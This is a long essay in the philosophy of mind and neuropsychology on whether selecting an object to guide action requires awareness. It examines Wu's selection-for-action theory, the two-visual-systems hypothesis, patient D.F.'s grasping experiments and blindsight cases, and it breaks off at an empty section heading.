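# Acting on what one does not see: does selection for action need awareness?

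## The claim and its terms

Brain damage left a woman known as D.F. unable to recognise shapes. When researchers asked her to show the angle of a slot, her answers bore little relation to the actual angle. But when they asked her to post a card through the slot, she turned the card to the correct angle as her hand moved and put it in.

Philosophers and psychologists have used cases like D.F.'s to argue that selection for action does not need awareness. Selection for action means picking one item out of several to guide what the agent does. Awareness means conscious experience of a thing or one of its features. Experimenters infer it from what people report, since they can't observe another person's experience directly. Milner and Goodale, the two psychologists best known for testing D.F., went beyond her case in *The Visual Brain in Action* (1998). They suggested that healthy people also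 use visual information that never enters their awareness to fit their hands to objects.

### Selection for action as a theory of attention

Most research on attention has treated it as protection against overload, letting through only part of what the senses deliver because the mind cannot process it all. In 1987 the psychologists Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann each argued instead that an agent must select because it cannot do everything at once. *Mechanisms of selection for the control of hand action* (Castiello, 1999) quotes Neumann on the "behavioural chaos" that would follow if an agent tried to perform every action for which it had sufficient cause. *Grasping a fruit* (Castiello, 1996) attributes the term "selection-for-action" to Allport. Someone choosing a piece of fruit from a bowl has many within reach, but only the wanted one should determine where the hand goes and how wide it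 opens.

Castiello's experiments suggest that people do not shut out the other fruits completely. His participants kept their eyes on a fruit in the middle and reached for it while counting how often a spotlight lit another fruit to one side. He measured the maximum grip aperture, the widest gap between finger and thumb during a reach, which grows with the size of the object and so indicates the size that guides the hand. People reaching for a cherry opened their hands wider when the fruit at the side was an apple than when the cherry was alone, and people reaching for an apple opened them less wide when the other fruit was a cherry. The effect disappeared when they counted flashes on the fruit they were grasping. Castiello concludes that people programme actions only for the objects they attend to, and that a distracting object disturbs the hand when it draws attention.

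The philosopher Wayne Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action*, built a theory of what attention is on Allport's idea. In his example, a person has a football and a basketball in view and can kick either ball with either leg, which makes four possible actions, but the person can do only one at a time. Wu calls the set of such pairings a behavioural space and the need to settle on one of them the Many-Many Problem. To act at all, an agent with many possible inputs and outputs must link one input to one output. Attending to the football consists in selecting it so that it guides the kick. More mental capacity would not remove the need to select, because an agent able to compute all four kicks in advance would still have to perform just one.

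The account excludes some kinds of selection that hardly anyone would call attention. A machine that sorts gum balls by size selects, and so does a neuron that fires for only one stimulus, but neither performs an intentional action. The account also excludes reflexes, because the stimulus allows only one response. The definition does not mention consciousness, and Wu says that the states in a behavioural space need not be conscious, so his theory permits selection without awareness. Whether this ever happens is a question for experiment. Wu's main evidence that it does is a man with blindsight, who responds to things in a part of his visual field where he denies seeing anything.

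More recently Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, has defended only half of the theory: if a person selects something to guide a response, then the person attends to it. He leaves aside the converse, that all attention is selection for action, which he reports Allport himself was inclined to deny. Wu argues that experimenters already rely on the first half. A psychologist who wants people to attend to one of two voices tells them to repeat its words aloud, and if they do so correctly, concludes that they attended to it. The same reasoning lets researchers study attention in animals that cannot take instructions. Experimenters have adapted the spatial cueing task, in which a signal indicates where a target may appear, for rodents, birds and bees. Bees have no neocortex, the part of the brain on which much of the research on attention in primates focuses, yet researchers credit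 them with attention because they can respond selectively to a place. The task does not show whether a bee has any experience of the place.

Critics have looked for cases of selection without attention, and Cat Saint-Croix proposes climbing stairs. Missteps on uneven stairs show that the walker uses the height of the next step to place her foot, but she is almost never conscious of doing so. Wu answers that she attends automatically, without noticing it. He compares this to eye movements. A person awake for 17 hours, whose eyes jump one to three times a second, makes between about 61,000 and 184,000 of these jumps a day and is unaware of most of them. The comparison shows that people often fail to notice their own attention, but not that the walker attends to the stair, and Wu mostly leaves it to his critics to prove that she doesn't.

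Denis Buehler bases his objection on the attentional blink, in which people who have just picked out one target in a rapid stream of images tend to miss another that follows soon after. Joo and colleagues found in 2009 that people could still tell during the blink which of two groups of circles had the larger average size, and Buehler took this as selection without attention. Wu replies that only focused attention was missing. Joo and colleagues' own remark that people judge averages best when they spread their attention supports this reply.

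A different difficulty concerns who does the selecting. Aaron Henry argues in *Attention as Selection for Action* that if attending is itself an action, then on Wu's account it requires a prior act of attending, and so on without end, and that if it is a reflex, the agent has no part in it. In *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, Wu describes attention as part of the action rather than something the agent adds to it. This avoids the regress but leaves unclear how much of the selecting the agent does.

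The word "attention" matters less to the question of awareness than these exchanges suggest. Someone who insists that attention must be conscious can describe Saint-Croix's walker as selecting without attending, but the walker still selects without noticing.

### Two visual streams

Much of the evidence for selection without awareness depends on a theory of how the brain divides visual processing. Two broad pathways leave the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. The ventral stream runs to the temporal lobe and the dorsal stream to the parietal lobe. In 1982 Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed, from work on monkeys, that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them, a division known as "what" and "where". Schneider had proposed a similar division in 1967, in which the cortex identifies objects and the superior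 colliculus, an older structure beneath the cortex, locates them. Ungerleider and Mishkin placed both functions in the cortex.

Their evidence came from lesions, as Ungerleider and Haxby (1994) recount. Monkeys with damage to the lower temporal cortex did badly at telling patterns, objects and colours apart, but could still use vision to guide their reaching and judge which of two identical objects lay closer to a landmark. Damage to the rear of the parietal cortex impaired reaching and landmark judgements but left the ability to tell patterns, objects and colours apart.

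Around 1990 two findings persuaded Goodale and Milner that "where" was the wrong word for the dorsal stream. The first was D.F.'s skill with her hands. The second, Goodale and Milner (2006) recount in *One brain*, came from Hideo Sakata's group in Japan. Other researchers had already found neurons in the monkey's dorsal stream that respond when the animal grasps something. Sakata's group showed that such neurons are sensitive to the object's shape and size, which would be unnecessary in a pathway that processed only location. Evidence from patients with optic ataxia, whose impairment is roughly the reverse of D.F.'s, also fitted this view. After damage to the parietal lobes, they reach inaccurately and fail to fit the hand to the object, although many can still report what the object looks like and where it is.

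In *Separate visual pathways for perception and action* (1992), Goodale and Milner therefore proposed a new division, between vision for perception and vision for action. This is the two-visual-systems hypothesis. On their view, both streams process the shape and position of objects but use the information differently. The ventral stream builds descriptions of an object's lasting features, which serve recognition, memory and planning. The dorsal stream works out, moment by moment, where the object lies relative to the hand or eye that is about to move, and stores nothing for later. Goodale and Milner wrote in 2006 that nobody now disputes that the streams exist. There have been long disputes about what each stream does.

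Milner and Goodale connect the hypothesis to awareness by suggesting that the ventral stream's way of coding objects, independent of the viewer's position, is the kind that can enter awareness. They suggest that an item does so when its coding is active enough to stand out from that of its neighbours. The information the dorsal stream uses to guide the hand stays outside awareness. Ventral processing can also stay outside awareness, for instance when a picture appears very briefly or outside the focus of attention, so "ventral" does not mean "conscious".

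### The argument

Stated in steps, the argument from cases like D.F.'s is this:

1. A person selects X to guide an action.
2. The person is not aware of X.
3. So selection for action does not need awareness.
4. So the presence of selection for action is no marker of consciousness.

One sound case would establish step 3, since a single counterexample defeats a claim about what selection needs. But it is hard to find a case in which steps 1 and 2 are true of the same X. A person who denies seeing something may have seen it faintly and thought the impression too weak to mention, in which case step 2 is false. Or X may refer to different things in the two steps. For example, a person can be aware of a slot but not of its angle. If she selected the slot and could not report the angle, the two steps are not about the same X.

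Wu stops at step 3, and step 4 needs support of its own. A marker of consciousness is an observable feature that makes it more likely that a system is conscious. It can have exceptions, just as fever makes infection more likely even though some fevers have other causes. To get from step 3 to step 4, one would have to show that systems without consciousness select for action about as often as systems with it. Experiments on patients and volunteers cannot show that, because all their subjects are conscious people who, at most, lack awareness of one particular thing.

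### Choosing the target and shaping the movement

Picking a pear out of a bowl involves target selection, which is settling which fruit to take, and movement specification, which is settling the grip, the angle of the wrist and the path of the arm. The two need not happen one after the other, but evidence about one may not be evidence about the other.

D.F.'s slot task shows why this matters. The experimenters told her what to do with the card, and there was only one slot, so she did not have to choose between slots. She got the angle right when she moved her hand but wrong when she reported it, and the angle is a detail of the movement.

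Milner and Goodale write that carrying out a movement may depend on control systems in the dorsal stream, but that choosing the goal object and the action to perform on it depends on the ventral stream. Goodale repeats the point in *Dissociations between conscious visual perception and the visual control of action* and adds that attention modulates both streams. So the theory that philosophers cite most often for unconscious action assigns target selection to the stream that supplies conscious perception. Some ventral processing is unconscious, so a choice of target need not be conscious, but the hypothesis alone gives no reason to think that people choose their targets without awareness.

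Experiments on healthy people also tie the choice of a target to perception. Deubel and Schneider (2003), in *Delayed Saccades, but Not Delayed Manual Aiming Movements, Require Visual Attention Shifts*, cite several studies in which perceptual selection was closely linked to the choice of the movement's target while people prepared to move. They found an exception for hand movements made after a delay.

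Wu would not draw the line so sharply, because he uses "select" more broadly. He argues that an agent who reaches for a glass selects both the glass and its exact width at the point of the grasp, even though her intention leaves the width unspecified. In this sense D.F. selects the angle of the slot, and if her reports are a fair guide to her experience, steps 1 and 2 are both true of that angle. One might object that a subsystem in her brain does this selecting and she does not. Wu replies that if the perception guiding a grasp were not the agent's own, she would not be responding to the world as she perceives it, as she plainly does in ordinary grasping. This reply is too quick. Perhaps the agent perceives the glass while a part of her brain that is not her perceiving sets the gap between her fingers, and only the larger movement is a response to the world as she perceives it.

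### How much of action is unconscious

All these cases threaten what the philosopher Andy Clark, in *Visual experience and motor action* (2001), called the Assumption of Experience-Based Control. According to this assumption, conscious visual experience presents the world in fine detail, and because of that detail people typically use it to control their fine-tuned movements. Clark questioned the assumption. His *What reaching teaches* (2007) describes the view that recent accounts put in its place, in which experience serves to form plans and to select types of action and their targets, while a largely separate, non-conscious route controls the movement itself.

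An action that unconscious visual states of the person guide is a zombie action, after the philosophers' zombie, a creature that has no consciousness at all. Wu, in *The Case for Zombie Agency*, distinguishes three claims about how common such guidance is in everyday bodily action:

- The Minimal Thesis: some of the visual representations that directly control and guide such actions are unconscious.
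- The Strong Thesis: most of them are.
- The Total Thesis: all the mental representations that control and guide such actions are unconscious.

The Total Thesis differs from the others in scope as well as number, since it covers intentions and memories along with vision. If it were true, philosophical zombies would be agents. Wu thinks the evidence supports only the Minimal Thesis, and he argues for it from the way people grasp discs under a size illusion. He limits all three theses to everyday actions to leave sleepwalking open as a separate case.

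Wu also separates these theses from the two-visual-systems hypothesis, disagreeing with Christopher Mole, who had treated them as true or false together. If one system produces visual experience and another guides movement, the Minimal Thesis plausibly follows, but the Strong Thesis does not, because the two systems could exchange information and conscious vision could still influence much of the hand's movement. Zombie action would also be possible with a single system, since some of its states could guide movement without being conscious.

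None of the three theses refers to targets. The Minimal Thesis could be true because of finger gaps and wrist angles alone, even if people consciously chose every object they reached for. Clark's 2007 account describes people roughly like this. To show that people can select targets without awareness, an experiment would need several items, a response that depends on one of them, and a participant who is unaware of that item itself, not merely of its width or tilt.

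## Patient DF grasps shapes she cannot see

In 1988, when D.F. was 34, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater made her pass out in the shower. She survived, but lack of oxygen had damaged her brain. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reports that when she came out of her coma, she could not recognise common objects, her husband or her friends by sight. She improved a little over the following weeks, but she never recovered from visual form agnosia, the loss of the ability to recognise or report shape.

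D.F. has sharp eyesight and sees colours and textures fairly well, which lets her recognise some objects. But she cannot tell a triangle from a circle by sight, or say how a pencil in front of her is tilted. She can recognise objects by touch and draw an apple or a book from memory, though she cannot copy a simple line drawing. Yet when she reached for the pencil, she turned her hand on the way and grasped it properly. Observations like this, and the ease with which she walked through cluttered rooms, led researchers to test her movements as well as her answers.

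### Showing a width and grasping it

Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, compared D.F.'s perceptual judgments with her actions. In the slot task, she judged the slot's angle poorly when she had to show it by rotating the card in her hand without posting it. She could turn her hand to the angle of a slot she imagined, so she had understood the task and her wrist could make the movement.

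They also gave her flat blocks of a kind devised by the psychologist Robert Efron. The blocks have the same surface area, weight, colour and texture but differ in width, and the narrower ones are longer. D.F. cannot tell them apart by the features she does see. She looked at six blocks, from 2.5 to 5 centimetres wide, one at a time, and opened her finger and thumb to match each width. The correlation between the true width and the gap she showed was 0.10, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. *Differences in the visual control of pantomimed and natural grasping movements* (Goodale, Jakobson and Keillor, 1994) compares this figure with those of ten healthy women, whose correlations ran from 0.66 to 0.91. When the experimenters named a size instead, D.F.'s correlation was 0.78, within the range of the other women, so she could show a size with her fingers when she did not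 have to judge it by sight.

When D.F. reached to pick up such blocks, she opened her hand wider for the wider ones. In the 1994 tests, her maximum grip apertures for the narrowest and widest blocks hardly overlapped. People open their hand to the maximum well before they touch anything, so she was not adjusting her grip by feel during the reach. In another experiment, Goodale's group gave her smooth, flat, pebble-like shapes, which slip unless held at suitable points. She placed her finger and thumb well, but did no better than chance at saying whether two of the shapes were the same.

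### How good her grasp is

Early descriptions of D.F. suggested that her hand movements were as accurate as anyone's. Himmelbach and colleagues checked this in 2012 by comparing her published results with those of 20 new volunteers of her age. According to Whitwell and colleagues, her grip on the blocks fell within the healthy range. She chose worse contact points on the pebble shapes than the volunteers did, and her card-posting was slightly but reliably worse.

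Neuropsychologists distinguish classic from strong dissociations in a single patient. In a classic dissociation, the patient fails one task and performs normally on the other. In a strong dissociation, the patient may have trouble with both, but the gap between them is far larger than in healthy people. D.F. showed a strong dissociation. Whitwell and colleagues reached the same conclusion after pooling the studies in which she grasped Efron blocks straight ahead of her in normal conditions. Her grip widened less with block width than other people's did, and her estimates of width did not vary with the blocks' actual width at all.

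When healthy people show the width of a block with finger and thumb, their estimates follow the true width more closely than their grips do, so showing the width is not the harder task for them. This counts against the idea that D.F. has one poor visual signal about width, good enough for an easy task but not a hard one. Such a signal could otherwise explain even a strong dissociation. Whatever D.F. uses to open her hand, she cannot use it to show the width, although both tasks call for much the same movement.

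J.S., a patient whose ventral damage is closer to the midline of the brain than DF's, also grasps shapes better than he can report them.

### Where the damage lies

In 2003 Thomas James and colleagues scanned D.F.'s brain. Her largest lesions, in both hemispheres, coincided with the lateral occipital area, a region of the ventral stream that healthy people use to recognise objects by shape. Line drawings produced no distinct response anywhere in her ventral stream, but coloured photographs produced one in the parts that survive. The front of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe that belongs to the dorsal stream, was more active when she grasped objects than when she reached to touch them. Healthy people also show activity there when they grasp an object, but not when they only judge its width.

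This fits the two-visual-systems hypothesis well. Even Schenk and Hesse (2017), critics of the hypothesis, grant that it gave a good account of a surprising set of observations. The fit is imperfect, though, because D.F. also has damage in the dorsal stream. The first scans showed a lesion where the left parietal and occipital lobes meet, and the most recent show lesions there on both sides, with shrinkage of the surrounding tissue. She points accurately at things straight ahead but makes gross errors with things off to the side, and she also grips objects there poorly. Rossit et al. note that misreaching to the side is a typical sign of optic ataxia, although researchers have widely treated D.F. as the mirror image of patients with that disorder.

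The scans show which brain areas are active while DF grasps, but they are not direct evidence about awareness. The inference that her dorsal processing is unconscious rests on her reports.

### Grasping after a pause

If the dorsal stream computes a grip only for immediate use, D.F. should lose her skill when she has to wait. Goodale and colleagues tested this in their 1994 experiments. D.F. looked at a block for five seconds, then closed her eyes while the experimenter took it away. Two seconds later she opened them and reached out as if to pick the block up. Healthy women doing the same task opened their hands less widely than in a real grasp, but they still adjusted the opening to the remembered width, even after 30 seconds. After two seconds, D.F.'s grip was unrelated to the block's width.

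D.F.'s hand still went to roughly the right place, and in a separate check she could remember a target's position among eight identical objects for up to 30 seconds. She could also mime. When she pretended to pick up an imagined hazelnut, tennis ball or grapefruit, her hand opened in proportion to the size of the real thing (a correlation of 0.85). Goodale and colleagues concluded that people who mime a grasp rely on a stored percept of the object, and that D.F. had none because she had never perceived the width.

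A later letter-posting experiment gave a different result. D.F. had to wait before posting, and when she could see neither the surroundings nor her moving hand, she was as accurate as healthy people. When those cues were available during and after the wait, healthy people benefited from them but D.F. did not, so she was less accurate than they were. Some usable information about a slot's angle can therefore outlast a delay in a person with her damage, which is evidence against the claim that the dorsal stream stores nothing. The result also suggests that part of her difficulty after a delay comes from failing to use landmarks, not only from lacking a percept of the object.

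### The challenge from touch

D.F. ended every ordinary grasp holding the block, but she touched nothing when she estimated its width. Schenk (2012), in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF*, proposed that this difference explained why she did better at grasping than at estimating.

D.F. looked into a mirror and saw the reflection of a cylinder, which seemed to stand behind the glass. The experimenter could put a real cylinder of the same size at that spot or leave it empty, without changing the view in the mirror. When a matching cylinder was there, D.F. reached behind the mirror and grasped it well, opening her grip wider for larger cylinders. When the spot was empty, her fingers closed on air, and over a run of such trials her grip stopped varying with the size of the cylinder in view.

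Schenk concluded that D.F. uses touch to make up for her poor vision of size. On his account, she has some visual information about where to put her finger and thumb, but it is too poor to guide them by itself. Feeling the object at the end of each reach lets her correct the next one. Whitwell and Buckingham, in *Reframing the action and perception dissociation in DF*, summarise this as touch calibrating her visual cues.

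If Schenk is right, D.F. is much weaker evidence for two separate visual streams. The consequences for awareness are smaller, because vision she could not report would still guide her hand, even if it needed help from touch. The cylinder changed from trial to trial, so the feel of the last one could not have given her the size of the next. Touch might have kept her visual signal accurate, but the size itself had to come from vision.

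Whitwell, Milner and colleagues, in *DF's Visual Brain in Action*, tested Schenk's account with a similar mirror. In the crucial condition, the same 4.8-centimetre cylinder was always behind the glass, while the cylinder in the mirror measured 3.5, 4.8 or 6 centimetres. Touch therefore gave D.F. no information about which cylinder she was looking at. If she depended on accurate touch, her grip should have stopped varying with the size of the cylinder in view, but it continued to vary with it.

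The table gives D.F.'s slope and the average slope of 24 healthy women. The slope is how many millimetres wider the hand opened for each extra millimetre of width. A slope of 0 means that the hand's opening did not change with width.

| Task | D.F. | Healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cylinder in direct view | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Grasping by mirror, felt size matching seen size | 0.33 | 0.55 |
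| Grasping by mirror, felt size always the same | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Showing a cylinder's width with finger and thumb | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| Grasping an Efron block | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Showing an Efron block's width | 0.06 | 0.95 |

Whitwell and colleagues describe D.F.'s mirror grasps as within the normal range because none of her slopes for grasping cylinders differed significantly from the other women's. This is generous, since her slope with constant touch was about half the average, and comparing one patient with a group whose slopes vary widely can miss a moderate impairment. The evidence against Schenk is that her slope was reliably above zero. Her grip also drifted towards the size she kept feeling, as the other women's did, so touch influences her hand in the ordinary way.

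The order of the grasps helps Schenk a little, because D.F. made 38 mirror grasps with matching touch just before the 27 with constant touch, and some calibration could have carried over. The cylinders were a more serious problem. A thicker cylinder is also bigger, and D.F. can see overall size to some extent, which is why she could show the cylinders' widths with a slope of 0.65. Her grip on them may therefore have drawn on something she consciously saw, and the same flaw affects Schenk's own experiment.

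For this reason, in *DF's Visual Brain in Action II*, Whitwell, Milner and colleagues repeated the test with Efron blocks and 20 new controls. D.F.'s grip followed the width of the block in the mirror even when the block behind it never changed, and her slope did not differ significantly from the controls'. Her estimates of the same blocks were at chance. The experimenters also used goggles that turned cloudy the moment she began to move. She scaled her grip without seeing the block or her hand during the reach, so she was using visual information she had taken in before she moved.

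If touch makes up for poor vision, D.F. should also estimate width better when she can handle each block after estimating it. Over 30 trials in which she did so, her estimates stayed at chance.

Whitwell and his co-authors argue that D.F. failed when her fingers closed on air because a grasp at nothing is a mime. People who mime rely on what they consciously perceive, and D.F. does not consciously perceive width. When the healthy participants in Schenk's experiment grasped at nothing, their hand opening increased more steeply with the size they saw, much as it does when people deliberately show a width. On this account, touching any suitable object, or even the table, at the end of the reach would be enough to keep the grasp a real one.

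In *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia*, Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015) found support for this in old data. In one of the 1994 experiments, D.F. had looked at a block and mimed picking up an identical one beside it. Goodale's group had judged her performance poor because her grip varied so much. But the blocks were only a centimetre high, so her fingers must have touched the table at the end of each reach. Whitwell and colleagues tested eight new controls with the same procedure, and D.F.'s slope was normal compared with theirs. In a second experiment, they tested healthy people with the object removed from behind the mirror. The participants reacted later, reached more slowly, opened their hands less and showed steeper slopes, just as they did when asked to mime.

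The replies refute the claim that D.F. needs accurate touch, but the two-visual-systems hypothesis now requires that the hand touch something at the end of its movement, a condition Goodale and Milner had not stated in 1992. One of Schenk's results is consistent with both positions. When the real cylinder stood in a different place from the one in the mirror, D.F. felt its true size on every trial and still failed to scale her grip. Schenk can argue that feedback from the wrong place is useless for correcting where finger and thumb should go, and his opponents can argue that she was reaching for a spot that looked empty. Ganel and Goodale have since defended the dissociation again in *Still holding after all these years*.

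### Naming a shape while reaching for it

D.F. can report shape better than the block experiments suggest if she is reaching for the object at the time. In *Concurrent visuomotor behaviour improves form discrimination* (2006), Schenk and Milner showed her a square and a slightly wider rectangle of equal area, in random order, and had her say which was which. She got 49.2 per cent right, about what guessing would give. When she named the shape while reaching to pick it up, she got 75 per cent right. Healthy women made no errors in either task.

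DF might have identified the shapes by touch, so on half the trials a motor pulled the object away when her hand came within 20 centimetres, and only those trials counted. She might also have felt how wide her hand had opened and worked out the shape from that. But the best possible rule for guessing the shape from her grip aperture would have been right only 62 per cent of the time, and she named the shape correctly more often than that. In a further experiment she named the shape before she started to move, and she was still well above chance. Her naming was worst when she planned to use both hands, which was when her grip distinguished the two shapes best.

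Schenk and Milner propose that D.F. can gain access to the dorsal stream's information while she is preparing to grasp. She seems to gain information about width rather than shape as such, since the improvement disappeared when the square and the rectangle had the same width. In later experiments with Efron blocks, D.F. did no better at estimating a block's width when she knew she would then pick it up, which is hard to reconcile with their proposal. Perhaps she cannot prepare to grasp a block while using the same hand to show its width.

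Philosophers can interpret the 75 per cent in opposite ways. Mole, who doubts that there is good evidence for zombie action, holds that people can be conscious of a size that they can express only with the body. Someone who cannot put an object's width into words may still think of it as "this wide", using her hand, shaped to grasp it, as the measure. Mole calls such thoughts embodied demonstratives. Applied to D.F., the proposal is that she is conscious of the slot's angle as she posts the card, and that researchers who ask her for the angle in some other way are asking for the wrong sort of report. She would then answer better during a reach because she has an experience while acting that she lacks while merely looking.

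Wu holds that some of the visual states that guide everyday action are unconscious. Someone who agrees can say that the state guiding D.F.'s hand also influences her choice between two words without becoming an experience. People guess better than chance about things they say they did not see, so a correct answer in a choice of two does not establish that D.F. saw the shape. Wu's own objection to embodied demonstratives is a reductio that relies on size illusions.

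The experiment counts against the simplest version of Mole's idea, that D.F. judges the width from her hand. She answered before her hand had moved, and her answers were least accurate when her grip was most informative. But Mole can still say that the hand expresses an experience without being its source. Deciding between Mole and Wu would require knowing how the block looked to her as she reached, and Schenk and Milner recorded only which of two words she said.

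In 2006, Schenk suggested a different account of D.F.'s deficit. He found that, in both perceptual tasks and movements, she did well when the task depended on position relative to her own hand and badly when it depended on relations within or between objects. If he is right, she can report some of the information that guides her hand when asked in the right way, and what she can use does not depend simply on whether she is acting or perceiving.

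### What D.F. selects

In the grasping tasks, D.F. sees that there is a block, what colour it is and where it is. She can keep track of one position among nine for half a minute. So if X in the argument for selection without awareness is the block, the premise that she is not aware of X is false.

If X is the width of the block or the angle of the slot, the argument is stronger. Her grip follows the width, and her reports do not. She had to show a width on every trial, and her answers carried no information about the actual width, so she was not just reluctant to mention a faint impression. She might still experience a width she cannot report, and the improvement during reaching is a reason for caution. But if her answers are a fair guide to her experience, her case is good evidence for Wu's Minimal Thesis.

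D.F.'s grasping is poor evidence that anyone picks a target without awareness. One could test that by putting two Efron blocks side by side and having her pick up the wider one. She would have to tell the blocks apart by width, which she cannot do just by looking. She might manage it while reaching, since she names shapes better then, but none of the grasping experiments gave her that choice.

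## Blindsight patients act on things they deny seeing

D.F. knew that a block was in front of her but could not report its width. People with blindsight often say that nothing is there, yet some can point at the object or shape a hand to fit it. If their reports match their experience, then unlike D.F., they act on objects they are not aware of.

### Testing a blind field

The primary visual cortex, or V1, lies at the back of the head. In each hemisphere it serves the opposite half of the visual field, so a stroke or injury on one side leaves a person unable to see half of the scene with either eye, a condition called homonymous hemianopia. Neurologists map the loss by perimetry, in which the person looks at a central point and presses a button whenever a spot of light appears elsewhere. The blind field is the region where the person does not press when a light appears.

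Researchers have tested G.Y. more than any other patient. The philosopher Ian Phillips writes in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that a traffic accident when G.Y. was eight cost him all of V1 in his left hemisphere except a small part that serves the centre of gaze. G.Y. says he lost all vision to his right and used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy.

For decades researchers assumed that any vision surviving damage to the visual cortex was conscious. Foley and Kentridge, in *Type-2 Blindsight*, describe how George Riddoch found in 1917 that soldiers with bullet wounds to the visual cortex were conscious of moving or flickering things in their blind fields. Monkeys without V1 could still detect and distinguish visual stimuli, whereas human patients said that they saw nothing, and this seemed to be a difference between the species. In the 1970s researchers began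 testing patients as they had tested monkeys, asking them to make a choice instead of describing what they saw, and some patients chose correctly more often than chance. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues named this ability blindsight and defined it as visual capacity "in the absence of acknowledged awareness".

In a forced-choice test, the patient must pick one of a fixed set of answers even if it feels like a guess. Kentridge and colleagues flashed a black disc in G.Y.'s blind field during one of two short intervals, and he had to say which interval it was. He would be right half the time by guessing. When he knew where the disc would appear, he was right on 98 per cent of trials at one location and 97 per cent at another. He reported being aware of the disc on 65 and 62 per cent of those trials, respectively.

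Weiskrantz used the term type 1 blindsight for performance without any reported awareness. In type 2, the patient reports some awareness of the stimulus, often as a vague feeling. Patients have described this feeling as a finger pointing through the screen, pinpricks or dark shadows, and often insist that it is not seeing. Foley and Kentridge say that most patients whose damage does not spread beyond V1 show both types. Which type they show depends on such things as the stimulus's contrast with its background and how suddenly it appears. So perimetry with small flashes of light does not establish what the same patient experiences when a solid block stands in the blind field.

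### Routes around V1

Researchers most often propose that the spared signal travels from the retina to the superior colliculus, then to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, and on to the dorsal stream and V5, a cortical area that responds to motion. A patient may also have working islands of V1, or intact cortex next to V1, so Phillips insists on careful mapping of each lesion. Nobody has mapped the lesion of D.B., Weiskrantz's first patient, because surgeons left metal clips in his brain.

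In *Human subcortical pathways automatically detect collision trajectory without attention and awareness* (2024), researchers scanned 12 people with hemianopia while objects moved away from them or approached on a course to hit or just miss them. In eight of the 12, objects in the blind field produced no significant activity in V1. The superior colliculus on the damaged side was still sensitive to whether an object was on a collision course. Four of the patients also took a visibility test and denied seeing anything in the blind field. During the scans, the patients did a task at the centre of the screen and did not have to respond to the moving objects, so the experiment supports the proposed route but does not show that it guides action.

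### Pointing and grasping

D.B. had a lesion in the right V1 and reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field. Weiskrantz, Warrington and colleagues found in 1974 that he could reach towards stimuli there more accurately than chance. He could also tell differently tilted lines apart, and an X from an O. Later tests showed that he did not detect shape, since he could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, or judge whether two letters in the blind field were the same. D.B. may not be a pure case of blindsight, since later reports suggest that he recovered some sight.

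Another early patient, E.Y., could reach for a light in his blind field. Asked what it looked like, he said "like nothing at all", but also that he had an impression of something being there, and a stronger impression of where it was than of what it was. Taken strictly, the first remark implies that he selected the light without awareness, but the rest of his report suggests that he was aware of its presence and location, the two things he needed to reach for it.

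In 1996, Marie-Thérèse Perenin and Yves Rossetti extended the work to grasping by studying a patient with hemianopia. *The Role of Haptic Expectations in Reaching to Grasp* groups this patient with D.F. and others whose reports of an object's shape, orientation or size are at chance. When these patients reach for the object, their hand forms a suitable posture well before it touches anything.

The patient S.J. lost the whole right half of her visual field after damage to V1. Whitwell, Striemer and colleagues (2011), in *Grasping the non-conscious*, found that her grip reflected the width of objects in that half when she reached for them immediately, but not when she had to wait. D.F.'s delayed grasps also lost this relation to width. Brain scans showed that pathways bypassing V1 had survived in S.J. She also had a small remnant of occipital cortex that could have explained her grip more simply,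 but Whitwell (2010), in *Preserved grip scaling to unseen objects following a unilateral lesion to V1*, reports that it did not respond in the scanner.

In 2018, Emily Prentiss and colleagues described another patient who, while reaching for an unseen target, turned the hand to match the target's orientation, an adjustment they called spontaneous. Wu cites this case in *Is Vision for Action Unconscious?* among those of patients who act reliably on things they deny seeing.

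Each of these studies tested one patient, and the patients differed in the site and extent of their damage and in what they could do. Together, the studies show that a feature the patient cannot report can shape a grasp, but they do not show how common this ability is among people with damage to V1.

### Steering round obstacles

People reaching across a cluttered desk rarely knock things over, though they give the clutter little thought. Striemer, Chapman and Goodale, in *"Real-time" obstacle avoidance in the absence of primary visual cortex* (2009), tested whether avoiding obstacles requires V1. Their patient, C.B., had no sight in the left half of his visual field after damage to V1. When he reached past an object in that half, the path of his hand varied with the object's position, although he said he was unaware of the object. The effect disappeared when he had to wait two seconds without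 vision before reaching. Medical Xpress (2009) quotes Goodale as saying that the patient seemed as surprised as the researchers, which is some evidence that he was not holding back a faint impression of the object.

Striemer and colleagues suggested that obstacle avoidance relies on old pathways beneath the cortex. Ross, Schenk and colleagues (2016) raised several doubts in *Avoiding unseen obstacles*. Much of C.B.'s early visual cortex outside V1 was intact and might have supplied the signal. Nobody had checked whether his avoidance was normal by comparing him with healthy people. C.B. also could not point to targets in his blind field, so whatever guided his hand past the obstacles did not let him choose a place to aim at.

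Ross and colleagues also thought that a single obstacle makes a poor test, because a person can swing the hand towards the empty side, and the obstacle's exact position matters less the further away the hand is. With an obstacle on each side, the safest path runs midway between them, so the person has to take account of both. The team contacted 42 stroke patients, found six with suitable damage, and compared them with six healthy people of similar age. All six patients avoided obstacles in the half of the visual field they could see. None reliably adjusted the hand to an obstacle in the blind half, whether there was one obstacle or two.

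Six failures make C.B.'s success look less typical, though they do not refute it. They also fit the idea that spared cortex was helping him, in which case he may have had some conscious vision too faint for him to report. Ross and colleagues describe a patient with visual extinction, who misses things on one side when there is something on the other. He adjusted his reach to the position of obstacles even when he could not say whether there were any, which separately supports the idea that people can avoid obstacles without awareness.

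The best-known case is T.N., who was left clinically blind across his whole visual field after two successive strokes destroyed the visual cortex on both sides. Unlike S.J. and C.B., he had no sighted half to rely on. In *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues describe how he walked down a long corridor containing barriers, and a video shows him turning to get round them. The walk is weak evidence of how fine his vision was, because he needed only to register that something large was in the way.

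### Who picks the target

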